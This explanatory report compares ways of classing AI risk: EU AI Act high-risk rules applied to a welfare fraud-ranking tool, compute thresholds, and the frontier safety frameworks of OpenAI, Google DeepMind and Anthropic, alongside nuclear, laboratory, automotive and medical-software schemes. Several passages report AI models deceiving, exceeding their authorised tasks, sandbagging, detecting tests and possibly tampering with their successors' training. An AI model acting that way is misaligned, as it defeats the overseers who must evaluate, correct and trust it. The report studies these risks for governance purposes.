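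Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists duties for high-risk systems that include risk management, data quality control, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Mills reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Providers therefore have a reason to try to avoid high-risk classification.

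Article 6(3) offers one. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of finished human work without materially changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review.
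- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat the four conditions as exhaustive. A system can leave the class only by meeting one of them, even if its provider can prove in some other way that it is harmless. A system that meets a condition can leave even if some risk remains. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives a looser reading, in which the conditions indicate that a system poses no significant risk in its actual application. The Commission's reading is easier to apply because the provider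 has to describe a task rather than estimate a probability.

An exempt provider must still write down its assessment and register the system. The Omnibus kept the register but removed parts of each entry, including the summary of the provider's reasons for the exemption. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to spot a bad argument than in Canada, where departments publish their answers to the government's questionnaire.

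Transparency duties help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. They have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued guidelines on them in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial. The Commission classes systems with these duties as "limited risk", one of four levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* counts three, because some legal scholars do not see limited risk as a separate level. Three levels seems the better description, since a chatbot that assesses benefit applications can have both transparency and high-risk duties.

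### Classifying the claims tool

The claims tool goes through the tests as follows:

1. **Is it AI?** The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A tool that learned its ranking from past fraud cases qualifies. One that only follows rules written by officials may be outside the Act altogether.
2. **Is the practice prohibited?** The ban on social scoring is the most relevant. One example in the draft guidelines is a welfare tool that predicts fraud from demographic, behavioural and financial data. The Commission puts it in the high-risk class, provided its scoring is not of the prohibited kind. Assume that the same is true of the claims tool.
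3. **Is it part of a regulated product?** No.
4. **Does it have a listed use?** Yes. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The guidelines include a very similar tool, which flags suspicious applications for a human to investigate. It is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.
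5. **Is it exempt?** No. The draft guidelines say that a system that scores or ranks data for a decision does more than a narrow procedural task, and that evaluating a specific case is not preparatory work. The tool also profiles claimants, because it estimates how likely each one is to have cheated.

The claims tool is therefore high-risk. Caseworker review does not change its class, because the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. An office cannot promise to review claims, get a lower class, and then stop reviewing them.

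Now change one fact. Suppose the tool reads each claim and says only which office should handle it. It no longer evaluates anyone's eligibility, so it falls outside point 5(a) and has no high-risk duties. Other changes would also matter:

| What the tool does | Likely class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks people's claims by suspicion of fraud | High-risk |
| Finds incomplete forms and returns them to claimants | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
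| Compares finished decisions with past ones for quality control | Exempt, unless it also profiles the caseworkers |
| Says which office should handle a claim | Outside the listed use |
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside the listed use |

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a ranking tool into several harmless-looking modules. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission would treat them as one system.

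The high-risk label may not affect the claims tool for years. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to December 2027. If the office starts using the tool before then and does not significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under the same conditions, a private company's system is exempt with no end date. This gives providers a reason to release systems early and then avoid major changes, including some that might make them safer.

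Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the matching duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

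### How consistently people can apply the classes

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify more than 100 AI systems under the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but the class of the other 40% was unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, which is a wide range for a law whose main duties depend on whether a system is high-risk.

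The figures do not describe the law now in force. The Commission's original proposal had no exemption like Article 6(3), so some systems that were high-risk under the draft could now fall outside the class. The exemption also creates new doubtful cases, because someone has to decide what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory". The Omnibus should make some product cases clearer, because lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component after finding that providers could not tell what it covered.

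The draft guidelines probably help more than either change, since they contain many worked examples. For a system like the claims tool, they leave little doubt about how to classify it. The guidelines were due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission didn't release the draft until 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

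Other examples in the draft also draw fine distinctions. A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the same application is high-risk. The distinction is sensible, but a caseworker could easily ask the same chatbot both kinds of question. The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. But if the summary leaves out a symptom and a busy caseworker reads only the summary, the software has influenced the decision. The Commission says providers cannot exempt a system simply by adding human involvement, but this example comes close to allowing it.

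A clearer text also does not guarantee honest classification. Providers classify their own systems, although authorities can correct them and fine those that deliberately avoid the high-risk duties. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* warns of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever way of calculating risk gives the result it wants. For example, it could define the harmful event narrowly, as an error on a single claim rather than any error in a year. At the claims tool's earlier error rates, with caseworker review, the chance of a wrongly stopped payment is 0.2% per claim but almost 100% per year. A company could also collect little data and then treat a harm it has never observed as having zero probability.

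The Commission's strict reading of Article 6(3) would limit such tricks, because a low probability would not be enough for an exemption. Providers could still describe a task as narrower than it is. Measuring the remaining disagreement would require several assessors to classify the same systems independently, using the final guidelines. The appliedAI figures show how often a class was unclear, not how often assessors disagree.

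### Legal classes and measured risk

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but its classes are not set by multiplying the two. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* argues that the Act puts severity first. Lawmakers identified uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and considered probability later, if at all. For instance, the ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions for certain purposes but none for systems that rarely make mistakes.

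The paper also argues that the classes balance harm against a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. For example, the Act generally prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons, when it is normally high-risk. The software may intrude on workers just as much in both cases, but lawmakers consider medical and safety purposes a better justification.

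Expected loss can make a terrible but unlikely harm look minor, and using severity first avoids this. However, the classes ignore differences in scale. At the earlier error rates, the claims tool's inherent risk is €6 per claim. A small town with 500 claims a year would have an expected loss of €3,000, and a national office with five million would have one of €30 million, yet both tools are high-risk. If the town built its own tool, even the lowest estimate of compliance costs would be about eight times its annual expected loss.

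That comparison is unfair to the Act in one respect, because the €6 covers only measurable losses. Wrongly losing benefits harms a family as much in a small town as in a large city. The Act protects each person's rights, so it makes sense that its classes don't depend on how many people a system affects. But anyone using the classes to decide where inspectors should go first would also need to know that number.

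*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* is a conceptual paper and did not measure harm from any systems. It found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's impact assessment or guidelines. It explains why legal classes and measured risk may differ, but it cannot show how often they do. Estimating that would require data on harm from comparable systems inside and outside the high-risk class.

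### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a class called "high-impact AI". A system belongs in it if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. The claims tool fits the last area, but someone must also judge whether its impact is significant. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm the class. If the ministry has enough staff to answer, this could make classification more consistent than leaving it to each company.

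Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, sorts AI systems into three risk levels. The high level covers systems that could seriously harm life, health, legal rights or important public interests. The medium level covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, which the EU mostly handles through transparency duties instead of a separate class. Providers classify their own systems and notify the government of any that are high or medium risk. The law's broad definitions can cover a new danger without an amendment, but they give providers less certainty than the EU's detailed list.

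### What classes by use catch and miss

The main advantage of a detailed list is that a provider can know its duties before it builds anything. The welfare office can read point 5(a) and plan for human oversight and good data. If the class depended on measured error rates, the office would have to build and test the tool before it knew its duties. A list also directs attention to people who may never see the system. A claimant cannot inspect the ranking software or switch to another welfare office.

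Because lists go out of date, the Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses that are at least as risky as those already on it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is faster than passing a new law, but the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a use outside those areas would require new legislation. So would a new ban, as with nudification apps.

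General-purpose systems are harder to classify because they have no single use. Under the draft guidelines, their purpose depends on how the provider presents them. If the provider describes a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This stops companies from selling a system for sorting job applicants while denying that this is its purpose. It could also bring many general chatbots into the high-risk class, and their providers would then have to manage risks they know little about in schools, courts and welfare offices.

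The coding agent's provider can avoid this by clearly and consistently selling the agent only for writing software, which is not a listed use. If a welfare office then adapts the agent to rank claims, the office changes its intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must give the office information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system. This result is right, because the danger to claimants comes from the office's decision to use the agent on them.

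Classification by intended use works much less well for a software-writing agent's ability to break into computer networks, which no provider would advertise as a purpose. Adding an entry to Annex III would not solve this, since the provider would still describe the agent as one that writes software. The Act instead deals with such abilities in the underlying model, through a separate chapter on general-purpose models that includes a class for those with systemic risk.

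## Classes set by training compute and capability

The coding agent's ability to break into networks comes from the general-purpose model inside it, so other products built on the same model may have that ability too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason to ask whether models need their own rules. A model acquires its abilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application shows all of them.

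Few governments have written rules based on training compute or capability. A survey covered 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, it found no binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions addressed uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities.

### The EU's systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other factors.

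Comparing a new model with the most advanced ones takes time and expertise, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

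Every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The ability test gets harder to meet as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP therefore falls further behind the best models each year, which gives its developer a stronger argument for removing it from the class.

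### Working out training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

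Suppose the coding agent's model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25.

This is 80% above the EU threshold, so the Act presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26. The same model is far below that, so the California law imposes no duties for it. The US federal government also used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, which made companies notify the government of training runs above that size and share the results of safety tests (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

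The number of parameters can be a poor guide to training compute, because some models use only a fraction of them for each token. If the coding agent's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its training would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. Later training can bring a model closer to the threshold, because the AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning in the total, along with the initial run and the generation of synthetic training data.

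### Where compute misleads

Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes an example in which efficiency triples in a year. At that rate, a developer could match the coding agent's model a year later with 6 × 10^24 operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the presumption would no longer apply. The Commission could still designate it, but would first have to find out about it, and the developer may have had no reason to notify anyone.

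"Effective compute" corrects for this by multiplying growth in computation by the gain in efficiency. In Anthropic's example, computation also triples, so effective compute grows ninefold. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a better guide to ability than training compute alone and reports that the leading companies used it in 2025 to decide when to repeat their tests. OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. During a ninefold increase, OpenAI would have tested three times and the other two once each. Effective compute is less suitable for a law, because someone has to estimate the efficiency gain and the developer has most of the data.

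Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs, which can affect what it is able to do. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 for the coding agent's model, so a 1,000-token answer takes 4 × 10^14. If the agent uses ten million tokens to try different ways into a network, it uses ten thousand times as much computation and may succeed where the short answer failed. Its training compute is 1.8 × 10^25 operations in both cases. Someone with a large budget could therefore bring out abilities that the developer never saw in tests that used less computation.

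Despite these faults, compute has an advantage over tests of ability because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Using it also requires no agreement about which abilities are dangerous, and it spares thousands of small developers from testing whether their models can help build weapons. This makes compute a reasonable first filter, provided that someone examines abilities afterwards. Its worst errors are the capable models it misses, because developers have reason to object when the threshold wrongly includes their models but not when it wrongly leaves them out.

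### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

The leading companies class their models mainly by ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

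Some worrying abilities have no assigned level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several as research categories, including undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI is still developing tests for these.

In September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. With the right tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step.

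The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say what those would be. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, a substantial increase, and OpenAI had to specify the safeguards at some point. But Caputo and colleagues valued tiers mainly because they commit a company in advance, and a company loses much of that benefit if it writes the rules for a class as the first model in that class arrives.

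The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework takes a more tentative approach to models that might evade human control. Testers set alert thresholds below the levels to gain time. When a model reaches a level, the company tightens its security and reviews a written argument for the model's safety before general release. For AI research abilities, it also reviews such an argument before large-scale internal use.

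The choice of areas matters as much as the levels. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them. An exceptionally manipulative model could therefore reach a critical level under Google DeepMind's framework but no level under OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest version listed on the company's policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It has four thresholds, and for each one it separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

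| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep current protections, such as content filters, or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded teams |
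| Could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that the systems will not do so |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Log and analyse all critical AI development work; test models' behaviour; do ambitious security research | Guard against leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

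Anthropic used to promise specific tests and lists of safeguards for future models. It found fixed lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument instead, which makes it harder to say in advance what would count as failure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether an assessment is good enough.

For now, Anthropic applies the fourth threshold only to AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it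 would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In the ninefold example, that would mean growth by a factor of about 76 instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

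Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress to within 2%, and under the safety buffer that Caputo and colleagues propose, a factor of 1.97 would have counted as crossing the threshold. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic concluded that the threshold had been crossed, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Outsiders cannot properly check the statement about research direction because Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind it.

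### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Older versions of the policy were stricter on paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls itself a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company's AI Safety Levels were sets of required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the commitment meant that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place before a model needed it.

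Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that general promise. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. It therefore says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

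The current policy still promises a delay in two situations, both of which involve models that have crossed the automated research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
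- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. The old policy did not guarantee a pause there either. From version 2.0, of October 2024, it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little in such a race. But whether development stops now depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, which used to matter only under an exception.

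The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause when no promise requires it. Seven months later it did, although it had given up its general promise to hold back models. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not cover development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls halting development infeasible and undesirable but wants the industry to slow down. Because no rule required the pause,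 the company can also end it without satisfying any rule.

### Placing the coding agent

To place the coding agent in each scheme, we assume it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably protected networks but needs a skilled person's help with well-protected ones.

| Scheme | Fact that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of 1.8 × 10^25 | Underlying model presumed to have systemic risk |
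| California's SB 53 | Same figure, below 10^26 | Outside the class |
| OpenAI | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets | High for cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind | Could add severe harm through major cyberattacks | Probably at the critical level for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | No threshold for hacking | No threshold crossed by hacking ability alone |

Now suppose the developer gives the agent better tools and it learns to break into well-protected systems by itself. It moves up to Critical under OpenAI's framework. Its position under the EU and Californian compute thresholds does not change, because better tools do not add to training compute. Its position under Anthropic's four thresholds does not change either. Anthropic may restrict hacking through other policies, but this framework would not require it to.

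The agent could still cross Anthropic's sabotage threshold because of where it is used. If an AI company relied on it to write the code that trains the next model, and gave it wide access and little supervision, it might be able to tamper with that model. It would not have that opportunity at a small web design firm. Anthropic's table refers to "capability or usage" thresholds, so even a scheme based on capabilities has to take some account of use.

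### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and includes the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

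They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

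The ceiling is more informative than the totals because a company cannot easily call a practice impossible if a competitor has already committed to it. A company could answer a low total by arguing that a standard borrowed from nuclear power is unfair to an industry a few years old, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established methods from other industries without any new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

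The top score for risk analysis was lower than for any other area. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for looking for dangers outside their existing categories, so a model with an unexpected kind of dangerous ability might not fit any class.

The scores are based on whether a company made a written commitment, not on the commitment's quality, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The scoring was partly subjective, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the proposal that supplied the benchmark. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework it has since replaced, so it does not indicate how version 3.4 would score.

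Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The fines make the framework's promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment such as "we may consider pausing" is almost impossible to violate.

### Companies as their own judges

The main objection to these frameworks is that the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) predicts that companies will change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and that they will treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold even when it technically hasn't.

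OpenAI soon provided a case that resembles the second prediction. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

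OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market because of its own test results, and said so publicly. This is good evidence against the most cynical form of the objection, that a company will always find a reason to pass its own product.

It is much weaker evidence that the classes work, because OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do in three areas. Deception does not move a model from High to Critical, although it can affect whether the safeguards are adequate. The case is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's release standards than about its risk classes. The company seems to have seen the need for firmer rules about behaviour. On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which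 a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

The decision may also have been easier than it looks. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest both favored the same choice. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people, such as an excellent research assistant that is also good at designing pathogens. A company that holds back a release may also keep using the model internally, where it could still tamper with code or with the training of its successor.

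Outsiders also cannot tell from a single case how often companies release models that should have failed. The public hears about a model that a company shelves, but has no list of models that passed because the tests were too easy or because they detected that they were being tested. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To tell whether the company had fixed the problem or relaxed its standard, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark for each model.

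Some outsiders are beginning to get that kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November 2026, in which staff from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on site to assess the company's models and safeguards. METR's work on Anthropic suggests that such reviewers can be frank. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review, and its executives still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

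## Risk classes in other industries and what carries over to AI

AI developers classify their own products, as do nuclear contractors, laboratories, carmakers and makers of medical software. But these other industries follow rules that someone else wrote, and an outsider can often reject their classification. Only the world's largest banks have their class assigned by a regulator.

| Scheme and status | What it measures | Who assigns the class | Do safeguards count? | What the class triggers |
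|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hazard categories (US regulation) | Amount of each radioactive material at a facility | The contractor, subject to government approval | Mostly no | How thorough the safety analysis must be |
| Biosafety levels (US guidance, binding for some work) | How a microbe spreads and harms people, and what the laboratory does with it | The laboratory, usually with its biosafety committee | Vaccines and treatments do; laboratory equipment does not | A package of practices, equipment and building features |
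| Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (voluntary standard, ISO 26262) | Severity, exposure and controllability of each dangerous malfunction | The manufacturer, with an independent reviewer | Drivers' reactions do; the system's own safety mechanisms do not | How strictly engineers must design and test the system |
| Medical-software classes (voluntary standard, IEC 62304) | The worst injury the software could contribute to | The manufacturer | Only safeguards outside the software | How much design work, testing and documentation the software needs |
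| Globally important banks (international standard, binding through national law) | How much damage a bank's failure would do | Bank supervisors, from figures the banks report | No | Extra capital and closer supervision |

### Nuclear sites, laboratories and medical software

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sorts its nuclear facilities into Categories 1 (the most dangerous), 2 and 3, with a further group below Category 3. Large reactors are in Category 1. For most other facilities, the contractor compares the amount of radioactive material with a table of thresholds. In the 1992 version of the standard, the Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 was 8.4 grams, and the fractions for different materials were added together. A laboratory with 5 grams of plutonium-239 (0.6 of the threshold) and another material at 0.5 of its own threshold had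 a total of 1.1, which put it in Category 3.

The contractor has to assume that ventilation, sprinklers and similar systems do not work, so the category comes close to measuring inherent risk. There are exceptions for some sealed sources and very strong shipping containers. A contractor can also divide a facility into segments and categorise each one separately, if no single accident could affect more than one of them. The Department of Energy issued extra guidance on these points because the 1992 standard lacked detail. Segmentation creates a temptation to divide a facility just to get lower categories, similar to the temptation to split an AI system into harmless-looking modules, which the European Commission warns about.

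A nuclear facility's category determines how much analysis the contractor must do. The contractor uses that analysis, rather than a fixed list, to identify the safeguards. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US oversight body, warn that a mistake in choosing the category can carry through the rest of the process. Category 3 requires less analysis than Category 2, so analysts at a facility in too low a category may never identify a safeguard that it needs.

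Each of the four biosafety levels is a set of safeguards. Staff in a Level 4 laboratory, for example, wear air-supplied suits or handle microbes only inside sealed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed routine tests on patients' samples at Level 2 but called for Level 3 to grow the virus.

Anthropic modelled its former AI Safety Levels on this scheme in 2023, but the World Health Organization had already moved away from it. The WHO's 2020 laboratory manual replaced the four levels with core requirements, to which a laboratory adds others after assessing its own work. Laboratories had been choosing the level directly from the microbe's risk group, which could lead them to overlook a dangerous procedure or build an expensive facility they didn't need. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for replacing its own fixed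 lists of safeguards.

IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, has three classes for medical software. Class C is for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury, Class B is for software whose failure could at worst lead to a less serious injury, and Class A is for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, and may then take account of safeguards outside it. For example, a mechanical valve that limits the flow from an infusion pump can lower the class of the pump's software, but a second piece of code inside the same program cannot.

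### From a steering fault to a safety level

ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous, then rate each combination on three scales.

Suppose a fault in a car's power steering makes the motor turn the wheels sharply at motorway speed.

- **Severity** runs from S0 to S3. A crash at this speed could easily kill someone, so the rating is S3.
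- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time on fast roads, so the rating is E4.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. If fewer than 90% of drivers could keep the car under control, the rating is C3.

The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but when none of them is zero, adding the numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Ordinary quality management is enough for anything lower. The steering fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the engineers have to meet level D.

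Level D includes a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, that allows about four such failures a year across the fleet. For software, the standard prescribes design and testing methods instead of an equivalent target, because software doesn't wear out at a rate that engineers can look up.

If the manufacturer fits a weaker motor that 99% of drivers could overpower, controllability improves to C1, the sum falls to 8 and the fault drops to level B. If it keeps the strong motor and adds software to limit the motor's force, the fault stays at level D and the software must also meet level D. This rule would suit AI well. A coding agent that lacks the ability to break into networks is like the car with the weaker motor. An agent that has the ability but refuses to use it is like the car with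 the limiter, so its developer would have to show that the refusals are reliable before relying on them.

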